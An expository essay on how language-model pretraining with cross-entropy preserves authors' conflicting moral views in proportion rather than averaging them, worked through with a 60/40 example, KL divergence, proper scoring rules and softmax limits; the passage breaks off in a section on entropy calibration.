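# Why cross-entropy training preserves conflicting moral views instead of averaging them

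## How a language model learns from authors who disagree

A large language model is a neural network that computes, given some text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers make one by adjusting the network until it predicts an enormous collection of existing writing as well as it can. The people who wrote that collection disagree about many things, including right and wrong. For example, some write that eating meat is wrong and others that it is harmless, and a developer who gathers text from the web will usually collect both views.

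The most common kind of training mostly preserves the conflicting views in a language model's sources instead of averaging them into a moderate one. Understanding why requires a little background on what these models compute and how software uses them to produce text.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model predicts tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words. Tokenizers tend to split words in other languages into more pieces. In the textbook's example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words but 27 tokens.

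Given some text, called the context, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin show an illustrative model that, after "So long and thanks for", gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The model outputs this whole list before any word is picked, so it can give probability to two answers that contradict each other.

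Multiplication extends this from single tokens to whole texts. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a very simple model, which uses only the previous word and takes its probabilities from 9,332 questions put to a restaurant guide. A sentence in that collection starts with "I" with probability 0.25. "Want" follows "I" with probability 0.33, "English" follows "want" with probability 0.0011, "food" follows "English" with probability 0.5, and the sentence ends after "food" with probability 0.68. The probability of "I want English food" is the product of these five numbers, about 0.000031. A large language model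 uses all the preceding text for each factor, often many thousands of tokens, but the multiplication is the same.

A moral verdict gets its probability in this way too. If the verdict takes several tokens, such as "not a problem", its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If several wordings express the same verdict, their probabilities are added. A text's stance is the verdict it gives on a moral question, such as "wrong" or "permissible". The stance split on a question is the share of probability that the model gives each stance or, for a collection of texts, the share of texts that take each stance.

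Earlier tokens also change the odds for later ones. Once the word "wrong" stands in the context, reasons against the act become more probable and excuses for it less so. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, has a nice example with rutabagas. A model that has just produced the claim that rutabagas are sentient now has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would write, however rare such people are in the training text. So a single passage can hold fairly steadily to one view even though, before the first word of the verdict, the probabilities were divided between two. (It doesn't always work. Andreas also shows passages that contradict themselves within a few sentences.)

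### Sampling

To turn probabilities into text, software needs a rule for choosing each token. Applying such a rule is called decoding. The simplest rule is random sampling, which draws each token with the probability the model gave it. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to rolling a die, though here the die is weighted. The software adds the drawn token to the context, gets a new list of probabilities, and draws again until it draws a special token that marks the end.

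Two runs from the same starting text can therefore produce different continuations even though the model hasn't changed. Over many runs, each continuation appears about as often as the model's probability for it would predict, so plain sampling is the baseline for studying which views a model has kept.

Commercial products usually reshape a language model's probabilities before drawing a token. They do this because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, there are so many unlikely tokens that together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. Reshaping the probabilities can also change which moral view a reader sees.

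### Pretraining, base models and assistants

The first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. The network reads a passage from the training collection (the corpus) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token the author actually wrote, and moves on to the next token. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

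One training text continues with "wrong", which raises the probability the network assigns to that word, and at another point in training a different text continues with "permissible", which lowers it. The network never receives a count of how many authors take each side of the question.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the typical size of a training corpus at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. It lists blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com and fandom.com among the most frequent sources in Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that many developers start from. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents a larger corpus, of about 27 trillion tokens, for a model named Soofi S. That corpus contains web pages, code, mathematics, sample instructions with their answers, and synthetic (machine-generated) text, so the "authors"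 a model learns from can include programs.

The human authors are also not a fair sample of humanity. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports that Common Crawl omits pages behind a login, including much of social media, and that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the rest. Jurafsky and Martin add that the text skews towards authors from the United States and other developed countries, and that developers filter it for quality and safety before training, using filters that make mistakes. If a model does reproduce the split of opinion in its corpus, it reproduces the split among texts that were collected and passed the filters, weighted by how much each side wrote, which can differ greatly from the split among people.

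*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus it examined, by ratios from 1.6 to 6.2. The smallest ratio means roughly 62 left-leaning documents for every 38 right-leaning ones. Training text on a contested subject ordinarily includes both sides in unequal numbers.

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken it to an author who can write many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum thread well requires some model of the people talking. A base model is awkward to converse with. Jurafsky and Martin describe researchers asking an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model produced a similar request, about the theory of gravity. This was a reasonable prediction,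 since lists of such requests exist, but it did not explain the moon landing. Researchers who want a base model's stance on something therefore write the start of a document that is likely to continue with an answer, such as an interview that breaks off just after the question.

Post-training turns a base model into the kind of assistant most people have used. Developers first train the model on example requests with good answers. They then usually train it by reward, raising the probability of responses that human or automatic judges prefer and of responses that a program confirms are correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Marks and colleagues describe the result as one character, "the Assistant", which post-training picks out and refines from the many that the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Even if it is incomplete, an assistant's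 answer to a moral question reflects both the corpus and whatever its developers rewarded afterwards, and it is hard to separate their effects by looking only at the answer.

### One hundred authors and one question

Suppose 100 people each answer the question "Is it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings?" in one word. Sixty write "wrong", forty write "permissible", and none write "it depends". A model then trains on these 100 texts, each consisting of the question and one answer. Nothing before the answer indicates who wrote it. For simplicity, each answer is one token.

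Splits of about this size are common in real opinion. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, a summary of a May 2026 poll, reports that 59% of Americans call medical research on stem cells from human embryos morally acceptable, and 57% say the same of buying clothes made of animal fur. Real polls can also show few people in the middle. On changing one's gender, the tables from Gallup (2026) show 57% answering "morally wrong", 38% "morally acceptable" and only 3% "depends on the situation". People had to volunteer that last answer, so 3% surely understates how many would have chosen it from a list. People writing at length also hedge a good deal more. The invented case leaves out hedging so that if the model outputs "it depends", it can't have got that answer from any of the 100 authors.

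When someone asks the question again, training could lead the model to respond in one of three ways.

| Possible result | "wrong" | "permissible" | "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the split | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Always give the majority answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Give a compromise | 0% | 0% | 100% |

People who say that a model averages its sources tend to have the compromise in mind. If sixty authors had graded the lie 10 (terrible) and forty had graded it 0 (fine), the average would be 6, a grade that nobody gave, and it would mean that the lie is fairly bad. A probability of 0.6 for the word "wrong" means instead that the flat verdict "wrong" comes up in six draws out of ten, and the equally flat verdict "permissible" in the other four.

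Because the model keeps the split, different people who ask it the same question will get opposite answers, each stated without reservation. This will frustrate anyone looking for the model's own opinion, but Andreas argues that the search is misguided for a model of this kind. The beliefs belong to the individual authors it imitates, and when those authors disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief on the matter.

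A single answer of "wrong" also can't show whether a model has kept the split or always gives the majority answer, since either model could produce it. Ten answers are better evidence, because a model at 60/40 would answer "wrong" all ten times only about 0.6% of the time. In 100 plain samples, such a model will nearly always answer "wrong" between 50 and 70 times. If the software provides the probabilities, a researcher can read them directly instead of sampling.

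The simplest kind of language model calculates how often each word followed a given context, so it would give "wrong" a probability of 60 out of 100 by construction. But counting doesn't work well for longer contexts. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, people keep producing new sentences, and even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. A neural network has to generalize from similar passages instead, so its probabilities might not match the ones counting would give. They might shift towards the majority view or towards some blend of views.

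Pretraining adjusts the model's probabilities to reduce the loss, the penalty for poor prediction. The loss is lowest when those probabilities keep the 60/40 split. Decoding and later training can still produce the majority answer every time, or a compromise.

For instance, software that always takes the most probable token will output "wrong" on every run, even though the model still gives "permissible" a 40% probability. Reward training can have a similar effect by changing the model itself. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes how it can turn a slight majority among the people who judge the answers into a strong preference for the majority's view. And if the example answers in post-training are even-handed, the assistant will learn to write "it depends", regardless of what the 100 authors wrote.

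The case for the thesis starts with a mathematical derivation about the loss. The derivation is exact, but it assumes a model with enough capacity and data to reach the lowest possible loss, and real models may fall short of that. Researchers have therefore also trained networks on artificial corpora, where they write the disagreement into the text themselves and so know the true split. In an early experiment, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 documents from three equally common types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets. Of the documents the network then generated, 31% fitted the first type, 33% fitted the second, and 36% could only have come from the third. That 36% reflects the third of authors in the training data who believed both sets, rather than a compromise between the first two types.

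Nobody knows how moral views are divided in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so researchers studying full-sized models use opinion surveys instead. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, sampled answers to 59 survey questions about economics from three base models and their post-trained versions. The base models' answers were closer to the spread of public opinion than the post-trained models' answers were. The direction of this difference is consistent with the claim that cross-entropy training preserves conflicting moral views, although the questions were about economics rather than ethics, and the public's opinions may be distributed differently from those in the corpus.

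Tests of chat models come closest to what users see, but they are the hardest to interpret because the corpus, post-training and decoding all affect the answer. The wording of the test also affects it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the judgments of models with those of people. Its prompts present a dilemma and require the model to call the main actor's behaviour either acceptable or unacceptable before giving its reasons, so a compromise can appear only in the reasons.

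## Why the training loss rewards matching the split of opinion

During pretraining, the training program looks up the probability that the network gave to each token an author wrote. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.51 for 0.6, 0.92 for 0.4 and 4.61 for 0.01. The average penalty over all the text is the cross-entropy, and pretraining consists of lowering it.

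Take the 100 one-word answers about lying to spare a friend's feelings, sixty of them "wrong" and forty "permissible". Let p be the share of authors who gave a particular answer, and q the probability that a model gives to it. The cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σ p ln q = −0.6 ln q(wrong) − 0.4 ln q(permissible)

where Σ means a sum over all possible answers. "It depends" drops out of the sum because nobody wrote it. It still matters indirectly, since any probability that goes to "it depends" can't go to the answers people did write.

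| Model | "wrong" | "permissible" | "it depends" | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the split | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.673 |
| Splits evenly | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Mostly compromises | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.609 |
| Nearly always gives the majority answer | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.854 |

The model that nearly always answers "wrong" has the highest loss, even though its usual answer matches most of the texts. Its loss is only 0.02 on each of the sixty texts that end in "wrong", but 4.61 on each of the other forty.

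Predicting an even split gives a loss only 0.020 nats higher than predicting the true split. The compromise model's loss is 0.936 nats higher than the true split's, nearly fifty times that gap. The loss therefore rewards keeping both views much more strongly than getting their proportions exactly right, and it would be unsurprising if real models did the first better than the second.

### Why no other split does better

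To see that no model can get below 0.673, subtract Σ p ln p from the cross-entropy and add it back:

H(p, q) = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the authors' answers, which measures how divided the authors are. It doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. Here it equals 0.673. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the authors' distribution to the model's, or forward KL for short. Training can remove this part of the loss, which is 0.936 for the compromise model and 1.181 for the majority model.

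Forward KL is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. Put q/p in place of t for each answer that somebody wrote:

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

The last step holds because the p's add up to 1 and the q's for those answers add up to at most 1. Both sides are equal only if q = p for every answer. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) uses this decomposition to show that cross-entropy has a single minimum, at the true distribution. A model can reach a loss of 0.673 on this question only by giving "wrong" a probability of 60% and "permissible" 40%.

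Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as a chosen population is. They expect more pretraining text from a population to improve the match, because cross-entropy pushes a model towards that population's distribution of speech. One drawback they point out is that a common opinion will come up often even if it is harmful. This happens because the loss depends on how often people wrote something, whether or not they were right.

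A model can give varied answers without matching the authors' split of opinion. The compromise model in the table has an entropy of 0.950, higher than that of the authors' answers, but most of the time it gives an answer that none of them gave. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that high entropy can come from real disagreement or from uncertainty that reflects no human position.

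### Proper scoring rules

Weather forecasters met the same problem decades before language models existed. When a forecast such as a 60% chance of rain is scored against the weather, the scoring rule should give forecasters a reason to announce what they really believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general property in 1956.

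A scoring rule is proper if reporting your true belief gives you the best expected score, and strictly proper if reporting anything else gives you a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to I. J. Good in 1952. Good's rule was the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper and is the same penalty that pretraining uses. A language model therefore gets the best expected score by predicting the distribution of the training text.

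Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One example is a penalty of 1 minus the probability given to the answer that turned up. A 60/40 forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a forecast of 100% "wrong" would have 0.40. A model trained to minimise this penalty would drop the minority view completely.

Cross-entropy uses the logarithmic score, which is one of a class of strictly proper scoring rules. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) treats the whole class as possible training objectives. Any of these rules would have its minimum at the 60/40 split, but they differ in how heavily they penalise a model that hasn't reached it.

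### The cost of leaving out a view

Suppose 40% of authors write "permissible" but the model's probability for it keeps shrinking. At a probability of 0.1, those authors' texts contribute 0.92 nats to the average loss. At 0.01 they contribute 1.84, and at 0.001 they contribute 2.76. Each further division by ten adds another 0.92, without limit, and at zero the loss is infinite. The Brier score is much milder. It squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so the penalty for any one answer is at most 1.

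In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) use this to explain why a model trained on forward KL tends to cover everything its source produces. This property is usually called mode-covering, where a mode is a common kind of output.

The opposite mistake, giving probability to an answer that nobody in the data gives, raises the loss only slightly. If a model gives 10% to "it depends" and divides the rest 54/36, its loss rises by 0.105 nats. *MIXCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that, for this reason, cross-entropy does little to discourage text that no human would write. An invented compromise could well remain in a real model as an occasional answer. It is much less likely to remain as the main one, because giving it 60% raises the loss by at least 0.916 nats, however the model divides the rest.

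Underestimating a view also raises the loss less the rarer the view is. If one text in a thousand takes some stance and the model gives that stance a probability of one in a million, the average loss on the question rises by less than 0.007 nats. The loss becomes infinite only at a probability of exactly zero, which does not guarantee that every view survives. A network could almost ignore a fringe position with little increase in loss.

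### How the two groups' texts balance

The network reaches the 60/40 split through small adjustments, each in response to one author's answer.

The network's last step produces a raw score, or logit, for every token. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If the author wrote answer y, the loss is −ln q for that answer, which works out as −z_y + ln Σ e^(zⱼ). Its slope with respect to each logit is simple:

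slope for answer i = qᵢ − 1 if the author wrote i, and qᵢ if not

Training moves each logit a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It raises the logit for the answer that appeared in proportion to how far that answer's probability fell short of 1, and lowers the logit for every other answer in proportion to that answer's probability.

When a model that predicts exactly 60/40 trains on all 100 texts, each "wrong" text raises the logit for "wrong" by 0.4 units and each "permissible" text lowers it by 0.6. The 60 increases total 24 units and the 40 decreases also total 24, so they cancel. The changes to the logit for "permissible" cancel too. The minority has fewer texts, but each one changes the logits more because the model gave it a lower probability.

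At any other setting, the texts' effects on the logits don't cancel. For the model at 98/1/1, the 100 texts together lower the logit for "wrong" by 38 units, raise "permissible" by 39 and lower "it depends" by 1. For the compromise model, they raise "wrong" by 40 and "permissible" by 20, and lower "it depends" by 60. In total, the texts lower each answer's logit by 100 × (p − q), or raise it if that value is negative. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, so the probability of "it depends" approaches zero without reaching it.

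The cancellation holds only across the whole set of texts. After training on a "permissible" text, a model at 60/40 shifts very slightly towards "permissible" until other texts shift it back. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, which makes these shifts smaller.

### Averaging opinions and averaging probabilities

With a different kind of output, the same authors would produce a compromise. Code "wrong" as −1 and "permissible" as +1, and train a network to give a single number, m, with the smallest average squared error. That error is

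0.6(m + 1)² + 0.4(m − 1)²

The slope of the average squared error is 2m + 0.4, which is zero at m = −0.2. The average error there is 0.96, against 1.6 for an output of −1. An output of −0.2 means faint disapproval, a view that none of the 100 authors holds. With absolute error instead of squared error, the best single number would be −1, the majority's verdict, so a single number cannot represent both opinions under either measure.

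*Mixture density networks* (Bishop, 1994) describes the same problem in tasks where one input has several correct outputs, because the average of correct answers needn't be correct. For example, ignoring air resistance, balls thrown at the same speed at 30 and 60 degrees land in the same place, but one thrown at the average angle, 45 degrees, goes about 15% further. Bishop's solution was to have the network output a probability distribution over the possible answers, as a language model does for the next token.

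The compromise came from asking for one point on a scale of opinion, not from squaring the errors. Brier's score squares errors too. If q is the forecast probability of "wrong", the expected Brier penalty is 0.6(q − 1)² + 0.4q², which is lowest at q = 0.6. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that squared error recovers the average of the outcomes, while a strictly proper score recovers their whole distribution.

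A model at the minimum of the cross-entropy does average something, namely the authors' probabilities. Suppose authors of type A always write "wrong" and authors of type B always write "permissible". The model's probability for any answer x is then a mixture:

q(x) = 0.6 × A(x) + 0.4 × B(x)

For "it depends", both A(x) and B(x) are zero, so q(x) is also zero. A mixture gives zero probability to any answer that none of its sources would give, even if it is a compromise between their views.

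A group of 100 undecided authors, each of whom would write "wrong" on six days out of ten, would produce the same 60/40 mixture. No model could distinguish the two groups from single words alone, but longer texts make this possible.

### From one word to a whole text

A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. Trauger and Tewari show that the forward KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is likewise the sum, over every position, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions. If a model matches the authors' next-token distribution at every position, given everything before it, then it also matches their distribution over whole texts, and plain sampling will produce each text as often as they did.

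Suppose the 100 authors also answer a question about lying to spare a stranger's feelings, and each gives the same verdict as before. A model that matches these texts has a total loss of 0.673 nats for the two answers, all of it on the first, because the first answer determines the second. A model that keeps the 60/40 split on each question but ignores its first answer when giving its second has a loss of 0.673 nats on each, or 1.346 in total, and 48% of its texts call one lie wrong and the other permissible. This second model would be correct if the authors were undecided and made up their minds afresh for each question.

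So cross-entropy is lower when a model keeps each author's views together and matches how common each view is. A stance's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, so a model that matches how often the authors write each text also matches how often they express each stance.

### What the derivation takes for granted

Zhang and colleagues list the ideal conditions: unlimited training data, unlimited model capacity and a perfect optimiser. No real model has any of these.

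With limited data, the loss is lowest when the model matches the split in the sample, which may differ from the split among everyone who might have written. If 60% of a large population would answer "wrong", a random sample of 100 will typically miss that figure by about five percentage points. Rare views may be missing entirely. For example, a stance that appears in one text out of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 texts, and about a 5% chance of being absent from 30,000. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that, in general, the data needed to cover a response grows in proportion to 1 divided by its probability. It also shows that a few uncovered responses can make the measured cross-entropy very large, or infinite, for a model that has learned everything else well.

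The data must also contain the disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers with cross-entropy on items that many people had labelled. Some classifiers received the full spread of labels for each item, and others received only the majority label. Those trained on the full spread ended up closer to the human labels on all three datasets. Forward KL was 0.319 instead of 0.367 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.361 instead of 0.430 for politeness, and 0.406 instead of 0.596 for ambiguous images. (The abstract gives an average reduction of 32%, but these figures average about 20%.) Using only majority labels removed the minority view before training began, so the loss could not restore it. Even the better classifiers were well short of a perfect match, since all three divergences remained far above zero.

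A limited network is a further difficulty. If it can't represent two views separately, the lowest loss within its reach may blur them.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can have sensible probabilities without reaching the lowest possible loss, as long as it has no easy improvements left. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability across a class of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability across the class would reduce the loss, and if the adjustment is simple enough to learn, pretraining should already have made it. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which kind of answer it will give.

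They tested this on four sets of questions, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They grouped answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one, and found that base models were reliably calibrated when answering in a word or a sentence. For example, answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. This supports the step from tokens to meanings, but it doesn't fully cover the moral case, because the questions had correct answers and calibration is an average over many questions. A model could overstate the size of the majority on one moral question, understate it on another, and still be calibrated overall.

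Zucchet and Linderman prove that once training has settled, a softmax model's average entropy equals its average loss on the training data. Both are 0.673 for a model that matches the 100 authors. The model at 98/1/1 would have an entropy of 0.11 and a loss of 1.85, so its training would be far from settled. In two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, they found that the two quantities closely matched. Since the loss can't be lower than the data's own entropy, these models are on average more uncertain than their sources.

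Zucchet and Linderman interpret this as probability leaking to text outside the data. Some of it might instead come from flattening, as when a 60/40 split drifts towards 50/50. An average over all tokens can't distinguish the two effects. Either way, it is evidence against the idea that pretraining in general drives models to the majority answer, though it doesn't rule that out for particular moral questions.

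Cross-entropy rewards a model for giving compromise answers, like any other stance, in proportion to how often people write them. If 50 authors had written "wrong", 30 "permissible" and 20 "it depends", the best model would answer "it depends" 20% of the time. Still, base models seem to favour one-sided answers where people disagree. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used GPT-4 to classify answers to contested yes-or-no questions, and found that the Llama 2 base model mostly took one side. Answers that presented both sides became common only after post-training.

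### Reverse KL

Swapping the roles of p and q gives the reverse KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

Reverse KL uses the model's own probabilities as the weights, which reverses the penalties. If the model gives "it depends" any probability, reverse KL is infinite, because no author wrote that answer. Answering "wrong" every time gives a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, even though it leaves out what forty authors wrote. This is why reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

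If a model is free to output any probabilities, its reverse KL is lowest when it matches the true split, where it is zero. A model that gives only the majority answer has a reverse KL of 0.51 when that answer's share is 60%, so Singh and colleagues are mistaken in claiming that this model has the lowest reverse KL for a split of 60/30/10. Reverse cross-entropy, −Σ q ln p, does favour the majority answer, because it leaves out the model's own entropy. In the 60/40 case it is 0.673 for the matching model and 0.511 for one that always says "wrong". Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained on reverse cross-entropy alone would end up producing just the most likely text. The two directions of KL have the same minimum, so they lead to different results only when a model can't reach it or hasn't yet. This is one reason the difference matters for small models and for reward training.

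Pretraining uses forward KL because it requires only examples of what people wrote. Reverse KL requires the true probability of whatever the model produces, which nobody knows for human writing. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a blog post, proves that within a broad family of divergences only forward KL allows training from examples alone. Its author and a colleague once minimised reverse KL by accident in early pretraining experiments. In theory the minimum was the same, but the models quickly collapsed, and their outputs were far less varied than those of models trained with forward KL.

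## When a limited model blurs opinions together

A network with too few parameters or too little training fits its corpus imperfectly, and cross-entropy determines which errors are penalized least. Researchers call forward KL, the divergence that cross-entropy training minimizes, either "mode-covering" or "mean-seeking." The two names seem to conflict, because "mean-seeking" sounds like the averaging of opinions that cross-entropy doesn't reward. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on training small language models to copy large ones, uses "mean-seeking" and associates it with answers that are varied but possibly nonsensical.

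Both names fit a standard example in which the model can have only one peak.

### One bell curve for two camps

Suppose people mark their view of a lie on a line. Half of them mark it near −1 ("wrong") and half near +1 ("permissible"), with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each camp. The model must describe them all with one Gaussian, or bell curve, by choosing its mean m and standard deviation s. Maximum likelihood picks the curve with the lowest average of minus the log density, which is cross-entropy for a continuous quantity. Apart from a constant, that average is

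ln s + (V + (M − m)²) / 2s²

where M and V are the mean and variance of the data. The best m is M, which is 0 here, and the best s² is V. Each camp's centre is 1 away from the overall mean, so V is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, and s is about 1.02.

The fitted curve is highest at 0, where there is almost nobody. About 38% of the samples drawn from it fall between −0.5 and +0.5, compared with 0.6% of the people.

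A narrow curve over the +1 camp would look more like real opinions, but its average loss would be 24.8 nats, compared with 1.44 for the wide curve, because the people near −1 would be ten of its standard deviations from its centre. To keep the loss low, a single bell curve has to be wide and centred between the camps so that it covers both. Reverse KL is instead lower for the narrow curve, at about 0.7 compared with about 3.7 for the wide one.

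The model assigns probability to the empty middle between the two camps because it is limited to a single bell curve. If it can use two, as Bishop's mixture density networks can, training with the same objective puts one on each camp.

### What a softmax can and cannot separate

A language model's last step computes a logit for every token, so it can give "wrong" 60%, "permissible" 40% and almost nothing to the rest. "It depends" is a separate answer with its own logit, not a midpoint between the other two.

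In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) use this to argue that the textbook picture does not apply to language models. They argue that mean-seeking behaviour requires continuous distributions and a model with a single peak. In small simulations, they trained a softmax with forward KL and with reverse KL, and after 200 passes both had matched the target, whatever its shape.

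However, the network can't set each logit completely freely. It condenses the context into a list of numbers called the hidden state, then computes each token's logit by combining the hidden state with that token's embedding, which is another list of numbers. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) points out that a token's embedding is the same in every context and that similar words end up with similar embeddings. This can stop a model from giving the highest probabilities to the right two words, as Chang and McCallum (2022) show in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. In their example, a jester has been debating whether to bow first to the king or the woman. The next word should be "woman" or "king", with a probability of about 40% each. GPT-2 gives "woman" 50%, "queen" 20% and "man" 10%.

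The cause is that the embeddings of the four words form a rough parallelogram, in which "king" differs from "man" about as "queen" differs from "woman". If the parallelogram were exact, then for every hidden state

q(king) × q(woman) = q(queen) × q(man)

If "king" and "woman" each had a probability of 40%, the product of their probabilities would be 0.16. The two wrong words could share at most the remaining 20%, so their product could be no more than 0.01. Because the two products must be equal, the correct words could have at most 25% each, and the wrong words would then share the other half.

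A split between two verdicts alone doesn't cause this problem, since one hidden state can produce any ratio between two words whose embeddings differ. The problem requires four related words. If writers on some subject divided between "immoral" and "legal", a model might also have to give some probability to "moral" and "illegal", though that is only a guess by analogy with the jester. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves more generally that when the hidden state has too few dimensions for the variety of predictions the language requires, the model can't match the true distribution in at least one context. The theorem gives no reason to think that contested moral questions are among those contexts.

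### Questions and authors that run together

A more ordinary cause of blurring is that one set of weights has to handle an enormous number of contexts. Suppose 90% of authors write "wrong" about lying to get a loan, but only 10% write it about lying to spare a friend's feelings. If both questions are equally common and a network can't distinguish them, it has to make the same prediction for both, and the prediction with the lowest cross-entropy gives "wrong" a probability of 50%.

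That prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, whereas the authors' entropy on each question is 0.325. Zucchet and Linderman proved that a settled model's entropy equals its loss, so the difference, 0.368, is exactly the forward KL that remains. They regard the single bell curve as a poor stand-in for a language model and replace it with a small softmax model that must store predictions for many contexts in shared weights. This model matches its source almost perfectly when there are few contexts, but minimizing forward KL leaves it more uncertain than its source when there are many.

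In the loan example, the model has averaged the splits on two questions, but it still answers "wrong" or "permissible" every time. It has lost the distinction most of the authors make between two kinds of lie.

A limited model can also mix different authors' opinions within one text, as did the model whose second answer about lying didn't depend on its first. The effect grows with the length of the text. If each of the 100 authors gives the same verdict on all ten questions in a set, only 0.6% of such a model's texts will do the same. A typical text will contain about six "wrong"s and four "permissible"s, and could easily pass for the work of a moderate who judges case by case.

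Part of the bell-curve problem therefore remains when the outputs are whole texts. The model covers both camps by producing combinations of answers that neither camp would write. With reverse KL, the same model would do best by answering "wrong" ten times, since any chance of producing a mixed text would make the divergence infinite. Modern language models do use their earlier answers, so they are unlikely to blur opinions this completely. They could still blur them to a lesser degree when an author's outlook shows only in subtle cues or far back in a long document.

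### Leakage

A model can also assign probability to text that nobody would write. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one over the whole vocabulary. The paper suggests that the uniform part comes from training on each passage only once, as developers often do. Unexpected words keep turning up, so the model gets a lower loss by reserving some probability for them.

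A leak that is spread evenly barely changes the balance between common views. If 1% of the probability leaks across 50,000 tokens, a 60/40 split becomes 59.4/39.6. But each of those tokens gets a probability of about one in five million, so a stance that one author in ten million takes would be indistinguishable from the leak. Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens can't remove the leak without removing such stances too.

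Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the leak during training. Their 2023 objective, MixCE, is a weighted sum of forward cross-entropy and an approximation to reverse cross-entropy, which penalises a model for producing text that people wouldn't. They had noticed that GPT-2 gave human text a higher average probability than its own samples, as one would expect if much of its output came from the leak. After further training with MixCE, GPT-2's samples without truncation were closer to human text in diversity, and human judges preferred them to samples from a model trained the usual way. With well-chosen truncation, though, the two kinds of model produced similar text.

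Small leaks matter more in long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being a leaked one, a 100-token text has a 37% chance of containing no leaked tokens, and a 500-token text has less than a 1% chance. Each leaked token also becomes part of the context for the next one. Hewitt and colleagues show the worst case with a model that predicts each word from the previous four. After a stray word, the training data doesn't contain the resulting four-word history, so the model can only draw words at random and produces gibberish. Neural networks recover better because they generalize from similar contexts, but they also drift.

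### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured the drift in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy while it generates text equals its average log loss on human text. To test this, Cao and colleagues let each model read its own output. Zucchet and Linderman's finding that entropy matches loss doesn't establish that a model is entropy calibrated, because it concerns a model reading its training data.

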